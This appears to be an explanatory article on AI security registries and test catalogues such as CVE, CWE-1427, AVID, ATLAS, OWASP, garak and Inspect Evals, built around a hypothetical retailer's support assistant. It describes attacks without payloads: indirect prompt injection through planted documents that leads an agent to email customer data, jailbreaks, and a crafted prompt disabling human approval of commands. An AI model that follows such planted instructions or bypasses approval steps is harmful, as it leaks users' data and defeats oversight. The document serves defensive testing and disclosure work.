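# Vulnerability registries and shared test catalogues for AI security

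## What registries and test catalogues are

A vulnerability registry is a public, curated list of vulnerabilities, flaws or attack techniques in which every entry has an identifier and a fixed set of fields. A test catalogue is a shared collection of security tests that anyone can run. Each test pairs an attack with a way to judge the result. Registries that cover AI systems include CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the general list for software), AVID (the AI Vulnerability Database) and ATLAS, a collection of attack techniques from the American non-profit MITRE. Test catalogues include garak and Inspect Evals.

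Suppose a retailer runs a customer-support assistant on a hosted language model, one that runs on the model company's computers. The assistant can search a collection of documents and send email, and it uses LangChain, an open-source framework that connects models to data and tools. When a customer asks about a late parcel, the framework searches the documents and pastes the passages it finds into the model's input, next to the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt). The model then writes either a reply or a request to use a tool. If it requests an email, the framework sends one without human review. The model, prompts, documents, tools, framework, serving software and permissions make up the assistant's stack, and something can go wrong in any of them.

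### Three things to look up

The retailer's security team might begin with the framework, LangChain. The CVE Program's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025) records one bug under the identifier CVE-2025-68664. LangChain can store its data as text and read it back later, and it marks its own objects in that text with a reserved key. Two functions did not neutralise the key when it appeared in outside data, so the framework could mistake a user's data for a genuine LangChain object when it read the text back. The record rates the bug 9.3 out of 10, or critical. It affects versions before 0.3.81, and versions from 1.0.0 up to but not including 1.2.5. A team that finds version 1.2.3 in its component inventory (the list of parts and their versions) can tell, without attempting an attack, that it has the faulty code and should upgrade.

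Upgrading LangChain does not address the risk of a hostile document in the store. To address it, the team needs a description of the attack technique, which ATLAS lists as AML.T0051.001. MITRE D3FEND's *Indirect* reproduces the text, which says that an attacker can plant instructions in a separate channel that the model reads, such as a database or a website, and may hide them from the user. The retailer's document store is such a channel, so the team has reason to ask who can write to it. But the entry lists no product, version or fix and includes nothing to run, and the team cannot tell from it whether this assistant would follow a planted instruction.

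A runnable test comes closer. Inspect Evals' *AgentThreatBench* includes a task with a simulated customer-support agent that can look up a customer, send a message and resolve a ticket. The task's eight samples include ordinary tickets, for comparison, and tickets where the customer's record contains an attacker's instructions to send private data elsewhere. The test checks whether sensitive fields, such as account numbers, went to someone with no right to them. The results show the team how a model behaves, though in the benchmark's simulated setting and not with the retailer's documents and prompts. Repeated runs wouldn't reveal the LangChain bug, because the scoring covers only the messages the agent sends and the tickets it resolves.

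One technique can also have many tests. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* applies the same idea to agents in a simulated workspace and a travel-booking app. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, added tasks to it, including one that uses injected instructions to try to make the agent send all of a user's cloud files to an unknown recipient. NIST, the US standards institute, reports that CAISI could often get the agent to comply.

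### Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and flaws

People use terms such as "vulnerability" loosely, and registries do not all define them the same way. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. The rules also define it more broadly as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, written or unwritten. Under both definitions, a vulnerability belongs to a particular product or system.

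The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists general types of mistakes in software and hardware, which it calls weaknesses. It defines a weakness as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities. The LangChain bug is an instance of CWE-502, deserializing untrusted data without adequate checks, a mistake programmers were making long before language models. A newer entry, CWE-1427, covers products that build prompts so that the model fails to distinguish outside input from the developer's instructions.

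"Flaw" is the broadest term. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use it for any conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. A flaw can exist without an attacker and before anyone is harmed. They use "incident" for an event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has happened in the real world.

In the retailer's case, mixing untrusted documents with instructions is a weakness. The assistant has a vulnerability if a planted paragraph can make it email out a customer's address. Inventing a refund policy when nobody is attacking it is a flaw, but not really a vulnerability in CVE's sense.

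### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Attack names describe what an attacker does and do not correspond one-to-one with weaknesses. CWE describes "prompt injection" as an attack-oriented term and notes that indirect injection or jailbreaking may have a different root cause from the one in CWE-1427.

NIST (2025) sorts these attacks first by who the attacker is. In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the system's main user and types to the model. In direct prompt injection, that user adds instructions meant to override more trusted ones, such as the system prompt. For example, a customer might get the retailer's assistant to ignore its instructions and reveal them. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack meant to get around restrictions on what the model may produce, for example to make a shopping assistant give instructions for building a weapon. The two overlap, since an attacker can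 use a jailbreak to override a system prompt.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker controls something the assistant will read and never needs to talk to the assistant. The user may be the victim. Suppose an outsider plants a document containing buried instructions in the retailer's store. Days later, an honest customer asks a question, the framework retrieves the document, and the model treats the buried text as a command. Because the assistant can send email, the model's mistake results in an action. According to NIST, agents are exposed because they work in a loop in which the model's output triggers a tool and the tool's result goes back into the model's input, so hostile text can enter at any turn.

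The difference matters when a team picks tests. A catalogue full of jailbreaks covers what a customer might extract through the chat window, but it may not cover attacks through the document store, which are arguably more dangerous for this assistant.

### The anatomy of a test

*garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) breaks a test into parts that are recognisable in other catalogues under different names. One part, the probe, sends the attack. Each garak probe targets one kind of vulnerability, and probes can send up to thousands of prompts in a run.

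The prompts go to a target (a "generator" in garak), which can be anything that returns text for a given input. The team can therefore run the probe against the bare model or the finished assistant, but only the assistant includes the retailer's own documents, email tool and permissions.

The tool records the target's response. For a chatbot, this is text. For an agent, the record should also include every tool call and its contents. An evaluator, which garak calls a detector, then checks whether the attack worked. The simplest evaluators search for keywords, such as a phrase the model would produce only if the attack had succeeded. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that this method catches a single known problem and does not generalise. For less clear-cut outputs, such as toxic text, garak also uses trained classifiers.

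A better evaluator for the retailer would check what happened in the application. Security testers call this kind of evaluator an oracle. AgentThreatBench's customer-support task uses one that inspects what the agent sent and to whom. A keyword search could wrongly record that the file was sent if the assistant says so without having called the email tool, or miss that it was sent if the assistant refuses in the chat after sending the email.

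Finally, garak produces a report made up of a log with one line per prompt (the probe, its settings, the target's output and the detector's results), a separate "hit log" of the exchanges that indicated a failure, and a summary page.

### The attack success rate

Most reports boil the verdicts down to one number, the attack success rate (ASR): the share of attempts that the evaluator counts as successful. If the evaluator gives attempt *i* a verdict *v*ᵢ of 1 when the attack succeeds and 0 when it fails, then over *n* attempts

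ASR = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ) / *n*

Say the team writes five poisoned documents and tries each four times, for 20 attempts. The evaluator finds that customer data left the system in three attempts. The attack success rate is 3/20, or 15%.

This calculation can go wrong in several ways. AgentThreatBench gives 1.0 to an attack that the agent resisted and 0.0 to one that worked, so the same 20 attempts average 0.85, and the team has to subtract that from 1 to get the attack success rate. Ordinary tickets with no attack in them also have to stay out of the count. Adding five of those would lower the rate to 3/25, or 12%, without making the assistant any safer. The average can also hide differences between documents. If all three leaks came from one document, that document succeeds 75% of the time and the other four never do, and an attacker who finds it will use only that one.

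An agent that does nothing can also reach a rate of zero. AgentThreatBench therefore scores usefulness separately, and in the customer-support task the agent must resolve the legitimate customer's ticket. An agent that scores high on security but low on usefulness is too cautious to do its job.

### Why a software record fits the framework better than the model

The LangChain record works because a given version of ordinary software either has the faulty code or does not, and that does not change over time. It also works because the supplier can publish a corrected version and customers can check which version they have. Under the CVE Program's rules, which build on these properties, a record must identify at least one affected product and should identify the fixed versions.

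*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes two positions in the dispute over whether AI vulnerabilities are different in kind from other vulnerabilities. One is that they are different because they exploit rules that a system has inferred from data and fall outside the traditional picture of how attacks work. The other is that only the outcome matters, so a command that leaks sensitive data exposes a vulnerability whether it goes through a database query or a language model. The CVE Program leans towards the second view, at least in that its rules forbid using the type of technology, including AI, as the sole basis for deciding whether to assign an identifier. That seems right for deciding whether the retailer's leaked emails count, but it helps less with deciding what to write in the field for the fixed version.

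*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) considered giving models their own vulnerability records as a thought experiment. It argued that a trained model is a software component with a defined version that can persist for a long time and enter a vulnerable state. A partial precedent was a 2019 CVE record for Apple's Face ID, describing an issue that Apple fixed by improving the machine-learning models. The paper's test case was a T-shirt pattern that fooled two object detectors trained on the same public set of images, and it was already unclear what the identifier should attach to.

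Hosted language models make this harder. Their behaviour is probabilistic, so a model may ignore a planted instruction nineteen times and follow it on the twentieth. CWE advises testers to run the same test case several times, and to test again whenever the model or its weights (the numbers set during training) change. Fixes may also be only partial. In one of CWE's examples, a developer reduces the risk of leaking a secret by adding a warning to the system prompt, but CWE notes that nobody can confirm the behaviour is gone without thorough testing and continuous monitoring.

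Providers also update hosted models while they are live, sometimes from day to day, as Derczynski and colleagues point out, so the retailer's test from last month may describe a model that no longer exists. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the channel through which the user reached it, and the location.

A single jailbreak can also affect many companies' services. In April 2025 CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). One jailbreak affected eight AI services and the other seven, with "almost the exact same syntax" each time. Under CVE's rules, products that share vulnerable code share one identifier and other products should get separate ones, but nobody had traced these jailbreaks to shared code. The note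 lists no affected versions or patch and reports only that various vendors had altered their services. The vendors also disagreed about whether there was a vulnerability. DeepSeek called it a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural-level vulnerability. The note marks DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first jailbreak but also names it among the services that jailbreak affects.

The lack of a patch also complicates disclosure. Researchers and vendors normally keep a new vulnerability secret until a fix is ready. Participants in the workshop behind *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) discussed at length whether this practice can work when a vulnerability may be impossible to patch.

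Registries have started to stretch the old format anyway. CIRCL's *CWE-1427*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, collects the CVE records filed under that weakness. One from November 2026 concerns Kiro Web, a hosted development environment from Amazon, where crafted content could let an attacker run commands in a subscriber's workspace. The record gives dates, 18 May to 30 October 2026, in place of version numbers. The problem arose in combination with agents running specific models, and the record names five examples. Amazon had already dealt with the problem, so customers had nothing to install.

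Amazon's record places the fault in how the product handled content, not in the five models, and faults of that kind are often the ones that can be repaired. NIST suggests treating models as untrusted components and designing the application to limit the damage from output that an attacker controls. The retailer could, for instance, let the assistant send email only to the address on the customer's account. That rule is ordinary code with a version number, and it either works or does not. The planted document may still fool the model, and the model could still put the wrong customer's details in an email to the right address.

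## What the public vulnerability registries contain

Amazon wrote the Kiro Web record itself and assigned its CVE number. Many suppliers do the same for their own products, because the CVE Program hands that job to outside organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). Open-source foundations, national incident-response teams, security researchers and bug-bounty companies can also become CNAs. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that there were more than 530 CNAs in August 2026.

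Some of these bodies publish a few dozen records a year and others publish thousands. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, which collects the records filed under the prompt-injection weakness, also shows a scorecard for each assigner. Over about 180 days, VulnCheck, a security company, had 10,299 records and Johnson Controls, which makes building equipment, had 43. CIRCL scores Amazon's records 94 out of 100 and GitHub's 72. The records in CVE follow the same format, but hundreds of different organizations write them, some more carefully than others.

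### How a flaw gets a CVE identifier

A researcher who has published a flaw in a commercial AI agent may want a CVE identifier for it. Under the CVE Program's rules, the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) whose scope fits best, usually the supplier, gets the first opportunity to assign one. If the supplier refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, the decision passes to a "Root", an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs. If the Root decides the flaw is a vulnerability, it must direct another CNA to assign an identifier within a further 72 hours. A supplier can therefore delay a record of a published flaw, but can't veto it on its own. Flaws that are still secret go through a dispute process instead.

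A CNA should assign an identifier when it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, the vulnerability is public or soon will be, and the product falls within the CNA's scope. The vulnerability does not need to have a fix, which helps with AI products.

Several exclusions in the CVE rules matter for AI. A behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability, which rules out the support assistant's invented refund policy. CNAs should also not assign identifiers for products that were never publicly available, so an assistant that only the retailer's staff can use would not get one. The customer-facing assistant is also unlikely to get one. The rules urge disclosure when a flaw could cause significant harm or when someone other than the supplier has to act. If the flaw comes from the retailer's own combination of prompts, documents and email permissions, nobody else runs that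 combination, and the retailer can fix it without telling anyone. CVE therefore mostly covers the parts of a stack that many organisations share.

It is less clear whether jailbreaks count as vulnerabilities. The rules advise against treating a way around a detector as a vulnerability unless the product explicitly claims to detect that pattern and fails. On a strict reading, a new wording that gets past a chatbot's content filter might not qualify. But in March 2026 INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, assigned an identifier to a similar flaw, though another CNA might have rejected the report. Users of a chatbot called Millie could get around its restrictions and obtain prohibited or off-topic answers. According to INCIBE's record, which GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* reproduces, an attacker could run unrelated tasks at the company's expense.

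### Thirty-two records for prompt injection

CWE sorts the mistakes behind vulnerabilities into a hierarchy, from broad families to specific types. CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection, sits under CWE-77, the much older entry for command injection, in which a program lets outside data become part of a command. CWE-1427 is a "Base" entry, the level CWE uses for weaknesses that are mostly independent of any one technology but specific enough to suggest how to detect and prevent them. The entry is based on submissions from 2023 and 2024. MITRE last revised it on 28 October 2026, with CWE 5.0, and still lists its status as "Incomplete".

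In early December 2026, CIRCL listed 32 CVE records that cite CWE-1427. An earlier copy of the listing at GCVE, with a record from August at the top, had 19. The total has risen steeply but is tiny compared with VulnCheck's output alone.

At least two of the 32 look like mistakes. One concerns IBM i, an operating system for business servers, which could load the wrong library and let a user gain extra privileges. The other, from Johnson Controls, describes an installer vulnerable to "search order hijacking", where a program looks for a file in the wrong place and finds the attacker's. Neither record describes a language model being fooled. The most likely explanation is that someone added a 1 to the front of CWE-427, the entry for uncontrolled search paths. A chart of the growth of prompt injection based on this field would include a few such errors.

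The count also omits some prompt-injection vulnerabilities, and these omissions probably matter more. Assigners can interpret CWE's caution about indirect prompt injection differently. VulnCheck filed an "indirect prompt injection" in an agent called LangAlpha under CWE-1427, but a CNA that took the caution literally would file a similar bug elsewhere, and the count would miss it. The figure of 32 therefore covers only records that assigners labeled CWE-1427, and the number of prompt-injection vulnerabilities with CVE identifiers is probably higher.

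The correctly filed records are still useful because they show where the damage happens. In Vikunja, a task manager, a project member could write instructions into a project title, and the software pasted the title into the trusted part of a coding agent's prompt. In GitLab, the AI code reviewer could expose information from projects that the user had no right to see. In Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a crafted prompt could switch off the step where a human approves a command. All three suppliers issued fixed versions.

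Severity scores are less helpful. Most records carry a CVSS score, a standard rating from 0 to 10 that assigners calculate from their ratings of how easy an attack is and what it damages. On version 4.0 of the scale, the Millie chatbot's off-topic answers score 8.7, the same as a LangAlpha flaw that lets an attacker run code and steal stored secrets. For Millie, INCIBE rated the harm to confidentiality as high and all other harm as none. For LangAlpha, VulnCheck rated every kind of harm as high but noted that the attack needs passive involvement from a user. Both calculations follow the CVSS rules, but a team that sorted its work by score would give the two flaws equal urgency, which can't be right for most organisations.

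### What US agencies add

A CVE record starts with whatever information the assigner supplied. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, takes in these records and adds to them, a process NIST calls enrichment. NIST's analysts have traditionally filled in missing severity scores and weakness types, and matched each record to standard product names called CPEs. A CPE gives the supplier, the product and often the version in a fixed format, so that a scanner can compare it with a company's inventory.

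CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds a shorter assessment to the record, noting whether anyone has exploited the vulnerability or published a working example, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and whether a successful attack would give partial or total control. For LangAlpha, CISA recorded within three days of publication that a working example was public, that the attack was hard to automate, and that a successful attack would give total control.

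These additions describe the danger in general. They can't tell the retailer whether its own assistant exposes the faulty feature to strangers.

### AVID: from vulnerabilities to reports

AVID set out to do for AI failures roughly what CVE does for software, using a broader definition of failure. It launched with 13 vulnerabilities and 5 reports (Majumdar, *Introducing AVID v0.1*). A report documents one occurrence, with evidence, and a vulnerability describes a recurring failure. If the retailer's team got its assistant to email out a customer's address, that incident could be documented in a report. If researchers kept finding the same failure in other companies' assistants, AVID could group their reports under one vulnerability. An AVID vulnerability is therefore closer to a CWE weakness than to a CVE vulnerability.

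AVID's *Database* sorts reports into four types by how much quantitative evidence supports them. If the retailer's team tries one poisoned document, customer data leaks, and the team describes what happened, the report is an Issue, the type for qualitative findings from one sample or a handful. An Advisory is a qualitative account that draws on several incidents. If the team makes 20 attempts and reports that 3 succeeded, along with the data and its scoring method, the report is a Measurement. A Detection is a Measurement that crosses a threshold, or passes a statistical test, that marks it as critical. Someone has to choose that threshold, and a 15% leak rate might be acceptable for a toy but not for a bank.

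AVID rebuilt its database in 2026. Majumdar reports in *What's New in AVID* that the release added 277 reports and narrowed the scope from all machine learning to general-purpose AI: generative models, hosted services such as ChatGPT, developer tools, and finished applications and agents. AVID kept its older records as legacy entries. The new material came from existing CVE records, tests with garak and the evaluation tool Inspect AI, jailbreak scans by the bug-bounty programme 0DIN, and failures that companies such as Wiz and Mindgard reported. It also includes published CVEs for the AI agent OpenClaw.

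None of the 277 is a vulnerability record. AVID has stopped adding those for now because, as Majumdar explains, the community hasn't agreed on what an AI vulnerability is, and AVID wants to work out a standard definition with practitioners first. This is defensible, since a database that issued numbers under its own definition would add to the confusion. But without vulnerability records, nobody groups the reports, so a reader can't easily tell how many separate problems they describe.

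The first 58 entries in AVID's list of 2026 reports are all Advisories that correspond to CVE records. Only two of their titles mention prompt injection. Most of the others describe familiar programming errors in AI software, such as missing permission checks, memory corruption in the PyTorch library and ways to write files where they don't belong. The LangChain bug is the same kind of error. AVID files these entries as Advisories even though a CVE record doesn't require any incident, let alone several.

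A stretch of jailbreak entries is followed by at least 51 in a row about a single model, Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each gives the result of one garak probe, and more than a dozen of the probes differ only in how they encode the attack text, for instance in Morse code or Braille. The results are useful because Moonshot publishes the model's weights, so anyone can repeat the tests on the same model, which is seldom possible with a hosted service. But the 51 probes don't represent 51 separate flaws, so AVID's contents are less varied than the figure of 277 suggests.

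AVID's own classification covers failures that CVE leaves out. One half, which AVID's *Taxonomy Library* calls the effect view, divides failures into security, ethics and performance. The invented refund policy could go under performance. The other half assigns each failure to one of six stages of development, from understanding the business problem to deployment. Since the rebuild, this classification has been one of several in a library, and users can sort the same reports by ATLAS technique or CVSS score instead.

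AVID has also made reports much easier to produce. One of its new tools takes a web address, reads the page and drafts a complete report for submission. Majumdar added this kind of help because almost all early contributors struggled to fill in the long form. It should bring in more reports, which someone will have to check.

### ATLAS: techniques and how well attested they are

ATLAS catalogues what attackers do. Each column is a tactic, meaning a goal at one stage of an attack, and lists techniques for reaching it. MITRE took this layout, and most of the tactics, from ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. Two tactics are specific to AI, according to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide by the training company CyberDefenders. One is gaining access to a model, which can range from sending it questions to holding its weights. The other is preparing an attack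 on the model, for example by building a copy to practise on.

Case studies list the techniques in the order the attackers used them. In 2020 Microsoft's red team (staff who attack their employer's systems to test them) targeted a model that allocated cloud resources. Without touching the code, they sent the model enough queries to build a working copy, looked for inputs that the copy handled badly, and used those inputs to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. A defender can go through the case and ask whether anyone would have noticed each step, starting with the unusual number of queries.

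ATLAS has grown quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies in the September 2025 release. CyberDefenders, a training body, counts 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies in the 2026.05 release, dated 27 May 2026. Including sub-techniques brings the total to about 170, which is the figure that EC-Council, another training body, gives for techniques. EC-Council also lists 35 mitigations. MITRE now publishes updates monthly (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*), so a count is of little use without its release number.

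Much of the growth concerns agents. Techniques that MITRE added in September 2025 include poisoning an agent's memory and getting it to send data out through its own tools. Companies that deploy AI contributed heavily. Cunningham and Dotter name 16 partners in the latest phase, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Siemens. Their involvement probably keeps the catalogue close to the concerns of large firms.

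Since September 2025, each technique has also carried a maturity label. MITRE calls a technique "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. ATLAS users can filter the matrix by this label, and a team with limited time could sensibly start with the realized techniques.

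But the label reflects the single strongest piece of evidence for a technique, so one incident is enough to make the technique "realized", even if it works on very few systems. A technique can also stay at "feasible" because victims haven't noticed or reported attacks that use it. CyberDefenders describes the 57 case studies as real attacks on real systems, but they include an exercise Microsoft ran on its own model, so not all of them were crimes.

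### OWASP's ranked lists

OWASP, a non-profit that offers free guidance on application security, publishes much shorter lists. The 2025 edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks broad risks, with prompt injection first and disclosure of sensitive information second. A separate list for AI agents, published in December 2025, starts with goal hijacking, where an attacker changes what the agent is trying to do.

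These lists are much easier to take in than a matrix of 170 techniques, and developers who have never thought about AI security can read one in an afternoon. CyberDefenders recommends them for vocabulary and for framing risk, and ATLAS for the detail. But each item covers a huge range of attacks, and the order reflects the contributors' view of the field as a whole, so it may not hold for a particular product. For an assistant that can send email without review, excessive agency (OWASP's term for giving a model more power to act than it needs) may deserve more attention than its sixth place suggests.

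### One flaw across the registries

These sources would treat the same flaw in LangAlpha, the agent with the 8.7 severity score, very differently. An attacker can plant instructions on a web page that the agent reads. Because the agent's tools for running commands have no list of permitted actions and don't require human approval, those instructions can make it run the attacker's code and hand over stored secrets. Three people found the flaw, and VulnCheck published the record on 20 October 2026.

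The AVID row below shows how AVID treated a comparable bug, not the LangAlpha attack itself. That bug is a prompt injection in GPT Academic, an open-source tool, and it also lets an attacker run code. The ATLAS and OWASP rows show where the LangAlpha attack would fit.

| Source | What a reader learns | What a reader doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| CVE record, from CIRCL | The product, the affected versions (up to 2026.09.07), the missing safeguards, the severity, and a link to a write-up with an exploit | A fixed version, the model behind the agent, how often the attack works |
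| CISA's note on the record | A working example is public, the attack is hard to automate, and its impact is total | Whether a particular company's installation is exposed |
| CWE-1427 | The general mistake and some ways to avoid it | That LangAlpha's command tools lack an approval step |
| AVID list (GPT Academic) | The type of flaw, the product, the CVE number, the label "Advisory" and a date | A success rate |
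| ATLAS | The stages: indirect prompt injection, misuse of the agent's tools, theft of data through them | The product, its version and any fix |
| OWASP Top 10 | Two broad risks, prompt injection and excessive agency | Anything about this agent |

LangAlpha users can find out that their software is affected only from the CVE record. The record lists no fixed version, so they must decide whether to add an approval step, cut off the agent's web access or stop using LangAlpha. ATLAS would be more useful to a team with a different agent, because it might prompt them to check their own agent for the same missing safeguards.

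A flaw listed in one registry can also take a long time to appear in another. AVID's entry for GPT Academic has a reporting date of 20 March 2025, but AVID added it in the 2026 rebuild, so a team that relied on AVID alone would have learned of the bug many months late.

None of these sources gives a success rate for the LangAlpha attack. A rate would be hard to include in a registry because it depends on which model the user has connected and how they have set it up. The linked write-up could help a team build a test, but the team would still have to define success.

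### The flood of 2026

The biggest strain on the registries in 2026 has come from bugs found by AI, most of them in ordinary software. AI models can now search code quickly and cheaply, and researchers have sent huge numbers of the results to suppliers and CNAs. The same overloaded suppliers and CNAs also have to handle records about AI products.

Cybersecurity Dive reports that GitHub published more than 7,000 identifiers in roughly the first seven months of 2026, which Madison Ficorilli of GitHub believed was already an annual record for any CNA. CISA's response team was handling between 360 and 400 cases at a time. Ficorilli described the first four months of the year as full of "AI slop", inaccurate reports that wasted maintainers' time. AI models then improved and most reports became valid. That made the remaining bad ones harder to spot, and Ficorilli said it can be easier to fix a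 plausible bug than to check whether it is real.

On 30 July the program held an online forum on the problem, and more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. According to notes published by the CVE Program (2026), some participants had received at least ten times as many reports as before. Participants described duplicates, invented evidence and long, polished reports of bugs that were not vulnerabilities. Many had backlogs in checking reports and publishing records. AI also saved them work, particularly in drafting records and reproducing bugs, but for many teams it didn't save enough to make up for the extra volume. The forum presumably attracted those with the most to complain about, and the organisers treated their polls as a trial run, so it is better evidence of which problems exist than of their scale.

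One speaker, Jerry Gamblin of the security company Empirical Security, thought the alarm was overdone, arguing that CVE exists to give vulnerabilities names, that a longer list partly reflects better reporting, and that only a small fraction of vulnerabilities ever need urgent action. This is a fair point about risk, but a longer list still means more work for the people who write and check the records, and their errors reach everyone who uses the data. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA, one of garak's developers, warned that AI-assisted reports can inflate severity, especially when a model has to produce a score directly. Models did better when they judged each part of the CVSS form separately.

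Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University told the forum that language models are better at recognising vulnerable code than at picking the correct CWE entry. They often choose the wrong entry from the right family. If more CNAs let AI fill in the CWE field, counts such as the 32 records for prompt injection could become less reliable as they grow.

The CVE Program has also given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary status as CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), which lets them assign identifiers to vulnerabilities that their models find in certain software. The program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets the terms for an initial six months. A human must validate each finding, and the company must provide reproducible evidence. The company may not assign an identifier for a product whose supplier is already a CNA. If the supplier isn't a CNA, the company must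 tell the supplier that it can choose one, and may publish its own record after 72 hours if nobody else has. The company should also propose a fix where it can, unless the maintainer doesn't want one.

The terms make those who cause the extra volume do much of the checking, which seems right. The 72 hours are more worrying because they leave very little time for a volunteer who maintains a small project in the evenings. Speakers at the July forum said such maintainers were already overstretched. The pilot's rules require the company to notify maintainers before it discloses a vulnerability publicly, but this doesn't give them more time.

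People inside the CVE program disagree about whether this will be enough. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads vulnerability response at CISA, told a security conference in August that CVE "will find a way to scale". Katie Noble, a member of the program's board, told another conference that week that she did not think it could keep up, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

### Records without product names

In April 2026, NIST decided to cut back to enriching only priority records in the NVD. For the others, users depend on details from the assigner and CISA, unless they pay for a private database or do the matching themselves.

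Product details can be patchy in the AI records that CIRCL lists. Amazon's record for Kiro Web includes a CPE name. VulnCheck's record for LangAlpha instead has a package URL, a newer kind of identifier, which points to the code on GitHub. A scanner that supports package URLs could find that record, but one that relies on CPE names would miss it. VulnCheck's record for REMS, a monitoring tool whose chat assistant can reveal its hidden instructions, and GitHub's record for Lavish, an editor with a built-in AI agent, have neither identifier. The Lavish record gives the affected versions as text, "< 0.1.43", which a program has to interpret.

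When an identifier is missing, an automated search usually returns no match instead of an error, so a company running a vulnerable copy of REMS would see the same empty result as a company running safe software. A person could find the record within seconds by searching for the product's name, but few companies can do that for every component in a large stack.

Wrong details also cause trouble. The Millie chatbot's record on GCVE lists version 3.6.0 as affected, but its notes give 3.6.0 as the version that fixed the problem. A scanner would therefore warn customers who had already updated. At the July forum, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat, an open-source software supplier, said that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers produce false alarms on a larger scale, which staff have to sort out by hand. Olandt suggested that companies put package URLs in their component inventories and search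 with those.

Small AI projects are probably the most exposed to the April change. Many are new, have odd names and change quickly, and NIST has less reason to prioritise them than the operating systems and office software that most organisations run. The pilot's rules help somewhat by requiring OpenAI and Anthropic to identify each product by its repository or download. For most other records, the details depend on how careful the assigner is.

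## Surveys of how flaws get reported

A registry can list only the flaws that somebody reports to it. Suppose a security researcher, testing a retailer's support assistant with the retailer's permission, finds that a planted document makes the assistant email out a customer's address. The retailer needs to know, and so does the company that supplies the model, because its model followed the planted text. Other companies with similar assistants would benefit from a warning. The researcher has to find out which of these companies accept such reports and how to reach them.

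### Twelve ways to report a flaw

For their work on FLARE-AI, a new reporting tool, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems. Four belong to AI developers (two to OpenAI, one each to Anthropic and Google). The others include CERT/CC, CISA, MITRE's ATLAS, AVID and the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm, mostly from the news. Between June and August 2025 the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The largest groups were academics (14) and people from AI developers (nine). Some security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting real flaws they had already found.

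Longpre and colleagues identified five recurring problems. The first is that people can't find the reporting forms. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC. Many jailbreaks are posted on social media instead. Researchers also found it hard to learn what would happen to a report, and the rules vary widely between reporting systems. Only three of the 12 systems (Anthropic's, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database's) accept anonymous reports. Nine offer a route to public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organisations.

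The second problem is working out what each system covers. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack, but its bounty programme accepts only three and sends content complaints elsewhere. The systems also classify flaws and harms differently, so a category on one form may have no equivalent on another.

The forms also vary in length, from seven fields on OpenAI's bug-bounty form to 53 on MITRE's. Most of MITRE's fields are optional, and CISA's form has the most required fields, 18 to 20. Reporters want short forms, but the people who receive the reports want detail. Most forms ask for the model's name but not its version or how the reporter accessed it, which developers need to know. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, which recipients said they need to know to prioritize reports.

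Fourth, Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, even when a flaw could plausibly affect both companies' models. A researcher who found a flaw like the jailbreaks that worked on seven or eight services would have to contact each company separately. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling in forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

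Some sharing between AI developers is private, so a comparison of public forms would miss it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describes a voluntary agreement among developers to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats specific to the most advanced models. The agreement may help with the worst flaws, but an outside researcher can't easily tell whether a particular report has reached the other companies.

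The last problem is that evidence of a flaw can itself be illegal. A researcher testing an image generator may cause it to produce child sexual abuse material, and possessing or submitting that material can be a crime. Of the forms compared, only the AI Incident Database's came with guidance on this.

### One report for several recipients

With FLARE-AI, the researcher would fill in one form and choose who should get the report. The form opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question ends the normal process and brings up directions to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine which questions come next. The planted document hasn't harmed anyone yet, but an attacker could use it, so the researcher would get the questions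 for a vulnerability.

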